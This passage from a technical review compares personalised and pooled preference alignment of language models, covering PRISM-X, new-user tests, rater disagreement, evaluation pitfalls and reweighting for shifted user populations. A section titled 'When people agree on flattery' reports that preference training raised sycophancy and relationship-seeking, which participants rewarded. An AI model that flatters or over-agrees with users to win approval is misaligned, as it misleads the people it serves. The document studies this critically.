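In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues asked people to judge models trained on their own earlier choices. In September 2025, about two years after the PRISM dataset was collected, they re-recruited 530 of its participants, born in 52 countries. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but participants' stated preferences were fairly stable. When they saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted.

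Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no training on PRISM.
- The pooled model was the base model after training on everyone's PRISM choices.
- The personalised model was the base model after training on the same choices with P-DPO, which learns a code for each person.
- The prompted model had a description of the participant in its instructions. Some participants got the 8B model and others a 70B one. The description contained either demographic details alone or these details plus the participant's stated preferences and a profile written by GPT-4o.

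The pooled model learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. DPO treats

β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

as the reward for response y to prompt x, and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀ is the probability under the base model, and β controls how far training can move the model.

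P-DPO adds the participant's code to the start of the prompt, where it takes up ten tokens, the units of text a language model reads. The code is a mixture of ten components that all participants share, so each person has ten weights of their own. Training gave equal weight to the loss with the personal code and the loss with a generic code. The other settings matched those of the pooled model, and both models went through the data once.

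Participants completed four rounds, discussing a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing, which was not a topic in the original dataset. In each round they wrote a prompt, picked the best of four answers, and then talked to all four models for at least two minutes. Finally, they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. Nobody actually paid for a subscription.

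| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Odds of that choice, relative to base | Rating, relative to base (95% interval) | Weekly price, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 (4.5 to 7.1) | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 (3.0 to 5.7) | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 (−4.9 to −2.3) | −$0.22 |

The pooled model achieved three quarters of the personalised model's gain in rating, and the remaining gap of 1.46 points was statistically significant. For the choice of first answer, the difference between the two models was borderline significant and corresponds to people preferring the personalised model about 53% of the time in a direct comparison. After the full conversations, the two models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first.

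Part of the benefit of training came from longer answers. The first answers averaged 355 characters for the two trained models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the personalised model still had a significant advantage over the base model on all three main measures, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The prompted model's poor results were largely due to its short answers. Kirk and colleagues caution that prompting probably works better with leading models than with the small ones they used.

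Even the small margin between the personalised and pooled models may not come from the personal codes, because the models were trained separately with different objectives. Participants never tried the personalised model with the generic code or another person's.

The main limitation for new users is that the experiment included only people whose choices were in the training data, so the margin measures how much individual data helps those people. A new user would get the generic code, which no participant tested, and the experiment did not include adaptation from a few labels. The pooled model had also learned from these participants, so its gain over the base model could be smaller for new users. The results of Eldagla and colleagues on Community Alignment suggest that this loss would be small, because their shared weights gave a gain of about three points for both seen and new users.

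### When people agree on flattery

A pooled model can easily learn a preference that most people share, but satisfying it is not always good for them. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. Training on PRISM raised sycophancy (which includes flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (such as acting like a friend or claiming shared experiences) by 0.63 points, and specificity by 0.46 points.

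Participants rewarded all three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, one extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the changes in the traits gives a rough estimate of how much each contributed to the difference of about 7 rating points between the two trained models and the other two: about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so the true effects could differ.

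Both trained models learned from the same kind of short-term judgement, so neither pooling nor personalisation avoids the problem. Personalisation could make it worse for some users. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on one person's past feedback may amplify that person's more extreme preferences.

### Simulated participants get the average right

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated participants. GPT-4o played each person, using their demographic details and self-described values and preferences. It ranked the models after either reading the real participant's four conversations or holding its own conversations with the models.

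| Judge | Correlation with people's overall preferences among the models | Picked the participant's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% |
| Random choice | none expected | 25% |
| The participant's own ratings | not applicable | 68.8% |

The last row compares participants' ratings with their own rankings. They ranked their highest-rated model first in 68.8% of cases, so even a perfect simulation could not be expected to match every ranking.

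The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the models almost perfectly, except that the version that read real conversations swapped the top two. Individual errors largely cancel out in an average over more than 1,800 rounds. This makes simulations useful for choosing between pooled models, but not for testing personalisation, which depends on individual judgements.

Random ordering also hid a strong position bias. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model shown first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one shown last only 7.2% of the time. The simulated participants were more alike than the real ones and much more sycophantic. Sycophancy from the user tended to make the model more sycophantic in real conversations but less so in simulated ones.

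### Tests on new users

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, did test adaptation to people outside the training data. Kang cites their study as evidence that pooled models often match or exceed personalised ones. They used three datasets:

| Data | Raters (N) | Labels per rater (n) | New users | Labels per new user, including test labels |
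|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 10 | 2,097 | 31 | 100 |
| PRISM | 1,232 | 22.1 | 139 | 14.5 |
| Pref-LaMP | 485 | 48.8 | 126 | 49.2 |

The TL;DR users each have one of two opposing style preferences, and the numbers of users match those in the PAL test with artificial length preferences. Rezk and colleagues created Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The preferred response is the title the researcher wrote, and the rejected one comes from a similar paper.

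All the reward models used small language models with at most half a billion parameters. Their accuracy for new users was:

| Method | TL;DR | PRISM | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 73.7% | 64.5% | 85.0% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 56.5% | 65.6% |
| LoRe, training features and weights in turn | not tested | 60.3% | 85.0% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 62.7% | 51.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.3% | 43.6% |
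| A small separate network for each user | 76.8% | 49.7% | 65.3% |

The PRISM figures come from the full test set. Rezk and colleagues' main results use only one comparison per new user, and the pooled model also leads there, with 77.9% against 74.3% for the best personalised model.

Personalisation clearly helped on TL;DR, where people had firm and opposite tastes. On PRISM, the pooled model beat every personalised method, but its lead over PReF was less than two points. A second pooled model, which averaged its scores over all the tokens in a response, reached 59.2% on PRISM, below four of the personalised methods. How researchers build the pooled model can therefore matter more than whether they personalise.

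Pref-LaMP is weaker evidence about tastes because a model can often find the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the researcher's style. The pooled model's 85% may mostly reflect this kind of matching.

Neither Rezk and colleagues nor Eldagla and colleagues could reproduce LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM. The released code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this bug, LoRe's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%.

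### Better reward models did not write better titles

A reward model is useful only if it improves what the language model writes. Fine-tuning a separate language model for every user would be expensive, so Rezk and colleagues used reward-guided decoding. As the language model writes, it considers several likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

ln(probability of the token) + λ × reward,

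where λ sets the influence of the reward model. This requires the reward model to judge unfinished text, although most of these models learned from complete responses.

The researchers first checked whether this combined score ranked the preferred response above the rejected one. The methods with the most accurate reward models were often not the best on this measure. Kendall's τ between the two rankings of methods ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR and from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

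They then had language models write titles for Pref-LaMP abstracts and compared these with the real titles using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. With a language model of seven billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Reward model accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | not applicable | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Random examples from the user in the prompt | not applicable | 47.4 |
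| Relevant examples from the user in the prompt | not applicable | 48.9 |

The pooled model and LoRe differed by almost 20 points in accuracy, but the titles they guided were equally good. Both sets of titles were only half a point better than unguided ones, so the guidance may have changed very little. The reward models' own scores were misleading. For example, the pooled model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time.

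Examples of the user's own titles worked best, which seems to contradict the view that individual data adds little. But the examples also show the language model what an academic title looks like. The experiment did not include examples from other researchers in the same field, which might have helped as much. The advantage also depended on model size, and the smallest language model did slightly worse with the examples than without them.

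### How far the results count against personalisation

Supporters of personalisation can point out that PRISM has few labels per person. Rezk and colleagues had an average of 14.5 labels per new user, some of which were used for testing. In the example with one feature and a standard deviation of 0.5, that would be too few for a personal estimate to beat the average across users.

In Community Alignment, however, Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights in separate analyses of 141 people with at least 200 comparisons each and 37 with at least 250. Removing the penalty on personal deviations made no difference either. A shortage of labels therefore can't fully explain the result, but the frozen embeddings may have lacked the information needed to tell people apart.

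PRISM-X also tested only one method of learning personal preferences from choices, P-DPO, which restricted each code to a mixture of ten components and spent half of its training on the generic code. If Kirk and colleagues obtained about as many comparisons per person as Rezk and colleagues did, P-DPO learned each participant's weights from only about 22 comparisons, using each comparison once. Another method might produce a larger margin, but the methods that Rezk and colleagues tried on PRISM give little reason to expect one.

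In theory, personalisation brings no gain when people agree, and Kang's guarantee requires users to differ in ways that can change which response is best for someone. Finding no gain is therefore compatible with the shared-dimensions view, because the people in the data may not have differed enough on the questions they asked.

In Personalized RewardBench, users did differ in what they wanted, and giving a model a user's actual criteria made it far more accurate. Making a pooled model larger did not reliably have the same effect. Ma and colleagues found that the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model was less accurate than the seven-billion-parameter version in all three subject areas. The prompts did not contain enough information about what these users needed.

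An average can also hide who benefits. The 1.46-point margin in PRISM-X could come from every participant liking the personalised model slightly more, or from one in ten rating it about 15 points higher while the others saw no difference. In the second case, the pooled model would be enough for most people but not for that tenth.

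## How much people differ, and what the tests can show

Whether personal weights are worth learning depends on how much people disagree, which varies widely between datasets. Chen and colleagues tested one method, PAL, on two image datasets that show this difference. The first, Pick-a-Pic, contains people's choices between pairs of AI-generated pictures. PAL could beat the best earlier model on it with only one prototype, which gives everybody the same reward. To make the second, Pick-a-Filter, they put colour filters on pictures from Pick-a-Pic and invented two groups of users, one preferring red tones and the other blue. On this dataset, PAL predicted up to 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model.

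The way researchers collect labels can remove disagreement from the data before training. Chen and colleagues point out that many preference datasets come with strict rubrics, and that a rubric "essentially crowdsources the criteria of the rubric". If the instructions define a good summary as one that covers every main point, a worker who likes short summaries still has to choose the long one, so the label records how well the worker followed the instructions.

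Constructed users have the opposite effect, because researchers usually give them firm and conflicting tastes. Each pair in Personalized RewardBench has one response that follows a person's criteria and one that avoids them. Ma and colleagues found that a language model and human reviewers favoured the same response in 97.5% of these pairs, but real choices are rarely so clear.

### Measuring disagreement

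Before comparing any methods, Dong and colleagues measured how often at least one person disagrees with the others, how often at least 30% of people disagree with the majority, and how often each person agrees with the majority.

| Data | People | Any disagreement | At least 30% dissent | Each person's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 constructed users | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% |
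| Reddit TL;DR | 5 workers | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% |

Users in P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset, disagree almost completely by design, because they hold opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Users in PersonalLLM disagree less overall, but one of them agrees with the majority only a third of the time.

Inconsistency alone could produce the TL;DR figures, even though they look like moderate differences in taste. Suppose five people with identical tastes judge the same pairs. They all recognise the better summary in half of the pairs and pick at random in the rest. At least one person would dissent on 47% of the pairs and at least two on 31%, and each person would agree with the majority 84% of the time. All three numbers are close to those in the table.

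To separate taste from inconsistency, we need to know how often people make the same choice when asked again. Dong and colleagues therefore define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and individual people's consistency. They had no repeated choices to measure that consistency, and assumed it was probably no higher than 0.9.

### Gains follow disagreement

They then tested eight methods on the three datasets. The table gives the accuracy of six reward models for people seen in training, using the largest training sets:

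| Method | P-SOUPS | Reddit TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 51% | 65% | 62% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| Separate model for each person | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Shared model with a code for each person | 86% | 68% | 88% |
| VPL | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| GPO | 51% | 59% | 81% |

On P-SOUPS, opposite tastes cancel out, so the pooled model scores at chance and personalisation can gain 37 points. On TL;DR, the best method scored four points higher than the pooled model and three points higher than a reward model not trained on data from these workers. Separate models for each worker did slightly worse than the pooled one.

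Averages also hide the results for the person with the most to gain from personalisation. For the PersonalLLM user who usually disagrees with the majority, accuracy was 35% with the pooled model, 57% with the shared model and personal codes, and 71% with a separate model. The method with the best average was therefore not the best for this user.

Dong and colleagues tested new users only on PersonalLLM. With 30 labels from each new user, the pooled model was 74% accurate, and borrowing the model of the most similar existing user gave 73%. Group preference optimisation (GPO) reached 83%. It trains a small network to predict a person's next choice from their labelled comparisons, so it learns how to adapt much as the meta-learning methods do. With 100 labels per user, it reached 85%, as accurate as a separate model trained on all of a person's data.

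This is a strong result for one dataset, but the researchers do not state how many new users they tested. GPO also performed at chance level on P-SOUPS, even for people it had been trained on. A method that adapts well to mixtures of reward models may therefore fail when people hold directly opposite preferences.

Training also lowered scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. A ready-made model scored 92% for safety and 84% for reasoning, but 82% and 77% after training on individual P-SOUPS users. Dong and colleagues call this drop a "personalization tax", but pooled training on the same data lowered the scores further, to 70% and 58%. The loss seems to come from fine-tuning on this dataset, and personalisation reduced it.

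### How consistent people are

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides one of the missing measurements of consistency. In the study, 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, where one answer used personal details they had supplied and the other did not. Ten participants repeated 75 of these choices after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for answers they had originally marked as much better and 59% for those they had marked as slightly better.

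This limits how accurate any model could be. If someone chooses A with probability p, the chance of making the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 68% when p is 0.8. A model that always predicted the more likely choice would then be right 80% of the time, and less often if some choices were firmer than others. The estimate is rough because it is based on ten people and treats a switch to "about the same" as a change of mind.

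Models can close part of the gap to the accuracy ceiling without learning each person's tastes. Ready-made reward models correctly predicted an average of 58.8% of the clearest choices in this study. A model with a single set of weights for everyone predicted 72.8% for participants it had not seen in training. It had access to each person's details but did not learn how that person's tastes differed from other people's.

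### How much people agree with each other

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers. Most disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two people both picked a side, their Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.68 would mean they agreed on 84% of those pairs.

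These people agreed with each other more often than the participants in the memory study agreed with themselves. The studies used different questions and answers, so we can't infer much about taste from comparing them. For that, we would need to measure both kinds of agreement on the same pairs. If people agree with themselves 85% of the time and with others 84%, personal weights can capture almost nothing that shared weights miss. They can capture much more if people agree with others only 65% of the time.

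Zhang and colleagues found lower agreement in their study of real users' conversations. Kappa averaged 0.43 when three annotators judged which personal details were relevant to a prompt, and was 0.31 when they judged whether a personalised answer was better than a generic one. But the annotators were judging for other people, so they could disagree about what a stranger would want even if their own tastes were identical. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports a similar problem. People asked to judge from another user's point of view agreed on 94% of ordinary prompts but only 40% of personalised ones, though the second figure comes from a small and very variable sample.

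Both studies that report kappa also left out people who disagreed too much. The first dropped one of its six annotators. Zhang and colleagues tried out seven people on the relevance task, removed two whose answers were unusual, and kept three whose pairwise kappa was between 0.4 and 0.6. This is a sensible way to exclude careless work, but it can also exclude people with uncommon tastes, who matter most to the question here.

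### Whether the differences are regular

Disagreement between people is useful to a model only if a person's past choices help predict their later ones. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE*, using a control that several earlier studies lacked, in which someone else's data replaces the person's own. The study gave language models up to eight of an annotator's past judgements, sometimes with that person's explanations, and had them predict whether the annotator would prefer response A, response B or neither. Each of the two tasks had 21 annotators.

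Accuracy on judgements of helpfulness was 51.5% with the annotator's own examples and 47.1% with another annotator's. For harmlessness, the figures were 47.7% and 45.0%. Both differences were statistically significant, so real people differ in ways that carry over from one choice to the next.

But the differences may have little to do with which answers people like. Always predicting an annotator's most frequent response worked about as well as the full method. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" in one also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.73. Knowing that someone often has no preference improves predictions but doesn't help a language model write a better answer for them. On the 20% to 23% of items where an annotator disagreed with the consensus, the method predicted the right response 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for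 guessing among three options.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users and compared these rankings with the overall one. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was only 0.04, which they take as strong evidence that an overall ranking fails most users. But with Elo ratings, another way to score the same votes, it was 0.43.

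Such a large change suggests that the personal rankings are unreliable. The users averaged 59 queries each, spread over as many as 20 models, which leaves about six votes per model. Even users with identical tastes would get quite different rankings from so few votes. Splitting each person's votes in half and correlating the two rankings would show how much of the difference is noise.

### Responses too alike to reveal a preference

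People can also differ without their choices showing it. If someone wants religious comfort after a bereavement and all four responses are secular, the dataset can't record that preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses written to express different values. Opinions varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers were much more uniform and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

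Each participant saw only about 14 prompts on the two main dimensions of values, so some of the variation between people is due to chance. The evidence about the model's responses is firmer. Four answers sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

They also relabelled the PRISM data as if every choice followed a single value, such as tradition, and trained models on it. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original responses hardly moved the models towards that value. Models trained on the more diverse responses beat the original models on that value about 70% to 90% of the time. Small gains on PRISM may therefore partly reflect the limited range of its responses rather than how little its people differ.

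This can't be the whole explanation, because Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights on Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built using the more diverse sampling. Either people's values affect too few everyday choices to matter in that dataset, or the frozen embeddings had lost the relevant information.

### A new-user test is as large as its number of people

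Suppose a method's accuracy averages 70% over 20 held-out users, with a standard deviation of 10 points between users. The standard error is 10/√20, or 2.24 points. With 20 users, a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors on each side, or about 4.7 points. The true average for new users could plausibly be from about 65% to 75%.

A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic, since He and colleagues report values between 7 and 15 for their best configurations and baselines. Part of this spread comes from having only 60 test choices per person. More choices would reduce that part, but not the real differences between people. With 100 held-out users the interval would be ±2.0 points, and with 400 it would be ±1.0.

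Reported gains are often smaller than this. On real choices, Cai and colleagues improved on the best competing method by about one point, and their TL;DR test holds out only 20 of 40 workers at a time. Across their 20 random splits, the accuracy of a ready-made reward model had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Since every split draws half of the same 40 workers, this implies a standard deviation of about five points between workers. The interval is then ±2.3 points for one group of 20 and ±1.6 for all 40. More splits would not narrow it further, because they add no workers.

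These intervals are for one method's accuracy. A comparison between two methods can be much more precise if both predict the same people's choices, because someone who is hard to predict lowers both scores. The precision then depends on how much the difference between the methods varies from person to person. If the standard deviation of that difference is three points, the interval for 20 users is ±1.4. To establish a one-point gain with 20 users, the standard deviation would have to be below about 2.1 points. PRISM-X could detect a small margin because its 530 participants each tried both models.

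### How a test can flatter a method

Test data can very easily overlap with training data by mistake. Chen and colleagues found that 58% of the test pairs in the second version of Pick-a-Pic also appeared in the training or validation data of the first. PAL trained on the first version scored 79.3% on the overlapping pairs and 70.0% on the rest. PAL trained on the second version scored 68.7% and 70.5%, so the overlapping pairs were not easier. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) reports that leaked data substantially inflates results in recommendation systems too. Holding out people does not prevent this, because a new user may judge pairs that raters in the training data have already judged.

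Researchers can also tune a method on the people used to test it. Suppose ten settings work equally well, but chance shifts each measured accuracy with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than average, which is more than many published gains. Cai and colleagues chose the number of training rounds by held-out evaluation on each dataset, which is harmless if the people used for this choice were not also the test users.

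A method also looks better if the baselines don't get the new user's labels, as in the comparison of PAL with P-DPO. For a fair comparison, a pooled model needs both the labels and a way to use them. It might take them in a prompt, or use them to adjust the shared weights cautiously.

Replacing people with language models can make personalisation look better than it is in two further ways. Zhang and colleagues had a model extract facts about users from conversations. Annotators found problems with 22% more of these facts when the conversations were real than when they were synthetic. Their most common reason for doubting a fact was overgeneralisation, such as concluding that someone is learning French because they once asked for a translation. Several language models used as judges also gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a personal detail, while human annotators showed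 almost no such preference.

### A fairer test

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* follows some practices that avoid these problems. People judged answers to their own questions, and nobody was in both the training and test sets. The researchers used only data from the training participants to write the criteria, fit the weights and choose the penalty on large weights. However, they tested only on clear preferences, so the accuracy does not apply to ordinary, closer choices.

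A fuller design for personalised reward models would work as follows:

1. Divide people into three groups, for training, tuning and testing. Open the test group's data only once all settings are final.
2. Keep prompts and responses in the test out of the training data, and take each new user's k labels from different prompts than their test comparisons.
3. Offer responses that differ in ways people might disagree about, without a rubric that settles the matter. Have several people judge some of the same pairs, and repeat some pairs after a few days.
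4. Give every method the same labels from each new user, with results for several values of k, including zero. To separate the gap between groups from the difficulty of the people, also run a fixed model on training and test users.
5. Test each new user with their own weights, the shared weights and another person's weights.
6. Calculate the difference between methods for each person, then report its average, its spread and an interval based on the number of people.

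The third step measures how much there is to learn, and the fifth shows whether the model has learned it. Adding the three-way data split described earlier can show whether a poor result comes from new comparisons or from new people.

Comparing two methods on new users takes hundreds of people. Suppose each new user makes 50 test comparisons and the two methods disagree on a fifth of them. The measured difference between the methods then has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points per person from chance alone. Detecting a true gain of one point with 80% probability requires just over 310 people, and more if the gain varies from person to person.

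Reddit TL;DR has far too few workers for this, and PRISM has a median of only 19 comparisons per person. Community Alignment comes closest, with 3,603 annotators, a median of 67 comparisons each, and 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

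## Whether raters resemble the people who come later

A test that holds out some of a dataset's participants draws its new users from the same pool as the raters, so it can't show how well a model will work for people who differ from those who signed up for the study. The guarantees from learning theory don't cover this case either, because they assume that training users and new users come from the same distribution.

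### Who becomes a rater

PRISM shows how hard it is to recruit a cross-section of users, even for researchers who try harder than most. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, where about two thirds of the fluent English speakers in the countries they covered lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Participants also had to live in the country of their birth, and every eligible person in Africa was in South Africa. They ran 33 separate studies so that the large national pools would not crowd out the small ones. In the US and the UK, they used samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Even there, Prolific could give a place to someone from another group if, for example, finding a person over 65 took too long.

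Of the 1,500 participants, 65% were White, 59% had a degree, half were under 35 and 7% were 65 or older. Only 4% were born in Asia, where more than half of the world's people live. All had a computer, spoke English and were willing to spend about an hour talking to chatbots for £9. The workers who rated Reddit TL;DR were a narrower group still. Only 21 of them gave demographic details, and about 85% of those had a degree.

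The participants' prompts were unusual too, because Kirk and colleagues asked for two thirds of the conversations to be about personal values or controversial subjects. Topics also varied between groups of participants. For example, older people asked more about travel and elections, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region.

### People who give feedback and people who don't

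A company can avoid recruiting raters by learning from its own users, but few of them rate anything. Over nine weeks, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for software developers. They left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. These ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two thirds of the users never rated a response. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation feeds, this kind of feedback often over-represents more expressive people.

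More people give feedback through behaviour such as copying an answer, because it takes no extra effort. But *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people copy good answers to factual questions and rarely copy anything from a casual chat, even if they enjoyed it. A model that treats copying as approval would learn mostly from people who ask factual questions.

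People who return for a second study can also differ from those who don't, but daily users of language models were not overrepresented among those who returned for PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues report that about 5% of returning participants had used language models daily in 2023, compared with 7% of the original sample.

### The same model with a different mix of users

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time for one group and 55% of the time for another. If the second group makes up 5% of raters, average accuracy is 0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 55%, or 74%. If that group makes up 40% of later users, average accuracy falls to 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 55%, or 67%. A test on held-out people from the original pool would still give 74%.

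Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to simulate a related problem, in which a randomly chosen group picks one of the 21 language models for everyone. They then measured how well the choice suited other people. Groups of ten chose worse models than groups of 100. A group of 100 men chose a worse model for the US population as a whole than a representative group of the same size did.

### Two limits on the damage

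We can limit how much a change in the mix of users can raise the loss. Write P(h) for the share of raters who are of kind h, Q(h) for the share of later users, and L(h) for the expected loss of such a person, which lies between 0 and 1. The average losses are L_P and L_Q, so

L_Q − L_P = Σ (Q(h) − P(h)) × L(h).

Only kinds of people who are more common among later users can add to this sum. Since L(h) is at most 1, the sum cannot exceed the total of Q(h) − P(h) over those kinds. This total is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

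L_Q ≤ L_P + TV, where TV = ½ Σ |Q(h) − P(h)|.

In the example, TV is 0.40 − 0.05, or 0.35. The error rate starts at 26%, so the bound allows it to reach 61%. It rises only 7 percentage points, to 33%, because the two groups' error rates differ by only 20 points, and 0.35 × 20 is 7.

The other bound uses M, the largest value of Q(h)/P(h), which is the density ratio. Each kind of person contributes at most M times as much to L_Q as to L_P, so

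L_Q ≤ M × L_P.

In the example, M is 8, and 8 × 26% is far above 100%, so the bound is useless. It works better for accurate models. If the error rate among raters were 1%, the density ratio would limit the error rate among later users to 8%, while the total variation distance would limit it only to 36%.

Neither bound helps with a kind of person absent from the raters. Suppose 10% of later users have a taste that no rater has. Then P(h) is zero, M is infinite, and the second bound gives no limit. The first bound still holds for the average loss, which can rise by at most 0.10 if nothing else changes, but the model could still be wrong every time for that 10%. More raters from the same source would not reduce their loss. Any guarantee for them needs an assumption about how they relate to the raters, such as shared features learned under user diversity.

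Both bounds also assume that L(h) stays the same. If later users supply fewer labels for adaptation, or the same kinds of people start asking different questions, L(h) can rise even if P and Q are identical.

### Reweighting raters by known traits

If we know how the raters differ from later users, we can give more weight to groups with too few raters. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) does this with post-stratification, a standard method from opinion polling. It divides raters into groups by traits such as age, compares each group's share of the raters with its share of the population, and copies the labels of under-represented groups until the shares match.

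In the example, the weights would be 0.40/0.05 = 8 for the second group and 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 for the first. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because only 50 of 1,000 raters would belong to the second group, and their opinions would determine 40% of the result. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives the equivalent of about 279 equally weighted raters.

The method needs the traits of every rater and reliable figures on the same traits among the people who will use the model. It also assumes that raters and later users with the same traits have the same tastes. A 70-year-old who does paid studies online may not be typical of other 70-year-olds. And if demographic traits do little to predict a person's judgements, as Orlikowski and colleagues found for new raters, weighting by those traits can't correct much.

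Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried this on PRISM. They used a lottery designed for citizens' assemblies to draw 145 of 1,394 raters, with quotas that matched US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They trained one model on this panel alone and another on all the raters, with each rater weighted by their chance of selection. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions, using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on.

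The weighted model beat one trained on the unweighted data in 52.0% of comparisons (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and the panel model beat the same baseline in 61.8%. Better representation can't easily explain this gap, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted and panel objectives are equal on average over possible panels. They drew only one panel, so the gap may be partly due to chance. The panel model also had a tenth of the data but the same number of updates, so it trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. This repetition is a less likely explanation, because the ranking stayed the same when they shortened the panel model's training.

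The 52% is a small gain, and weighting by traits may not account for all of it. The weighted model also corrected for how many comparisons each rater supplied, while the unweighted model gave more influence to raters who supplied more. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from the US study, so the method often used, for example, a British rater to represent an American of the same age and religion.

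### Preparing for an unknown mix

Developers often don't know who will use a model. They can then train it to do as well as possible under the least favourable mixture of groups:

minimise over θ the maximum over ω of Σ ω_g × L_g(θ).

Here L_g is the loss of group g and ω_g is its share of the mixture. In 2019, researchers proposed this objective under the name agnostic federated learning. If any mixture is possible, the worst one consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the method minimises the loss of the worst-served group.

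That is often too pessimistic. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, limit the total variation distance between the mixture and the training proportions. With a limit of 0.35, the worst mixture in the running example has 40% of its people in the second group and an error rate of 33%, the same as for the later users. Jian and Yang add separate allowances for changes in prompts and in preferences within each group. Their bound on the error in the learned parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons from the smallest group, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons from that group.

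Someone still has to define the groups and choose the limit. An alternative that needs no groups is to minimise the average loss over the worst-served fraction of raters. This also protects against a change in the mix, because the average loss of the worst-served fraction f is the highest average that any new mixture can produce if no kind of person becomes more than 1/f times as common. For the ratio of 8 in the example, f is one eighth. The worst-served eighth of raters contains the whole second group (5% of raters) and another 7.5% from the first. Its error rate is

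(5 × 45% + 7.5 × 25%) / 12.5 = 33%.

The simple density-ratio bound was useless here, but this version gives the right answer.

The worst-served people are hard to distinguish from those whose few labels happen to be inconsistent. That may be why emphasising hard-to-fit raters, a milder version of the same idea, made little difference in Cai and colleagues' work.

*Advocating for the Silent* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) addresses people who never take part in federated learning. It multiplies the loss on each example by ln(1/P), where P is the example's probability in the training population, because examples that are rare among participants may be common among everyone else. In the running example, if P were the probability of each person's group, the 5% group would receive about 75% of the total weight, well above its 40% share of later users. The method assumes that the later population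 is much more even than the training population, rather than using knowledge of it. Kinds of people with no examples in training still get no weight, and some of the rare choices that the method upweights in preference data may just be mistakes.

### What protection costs on average

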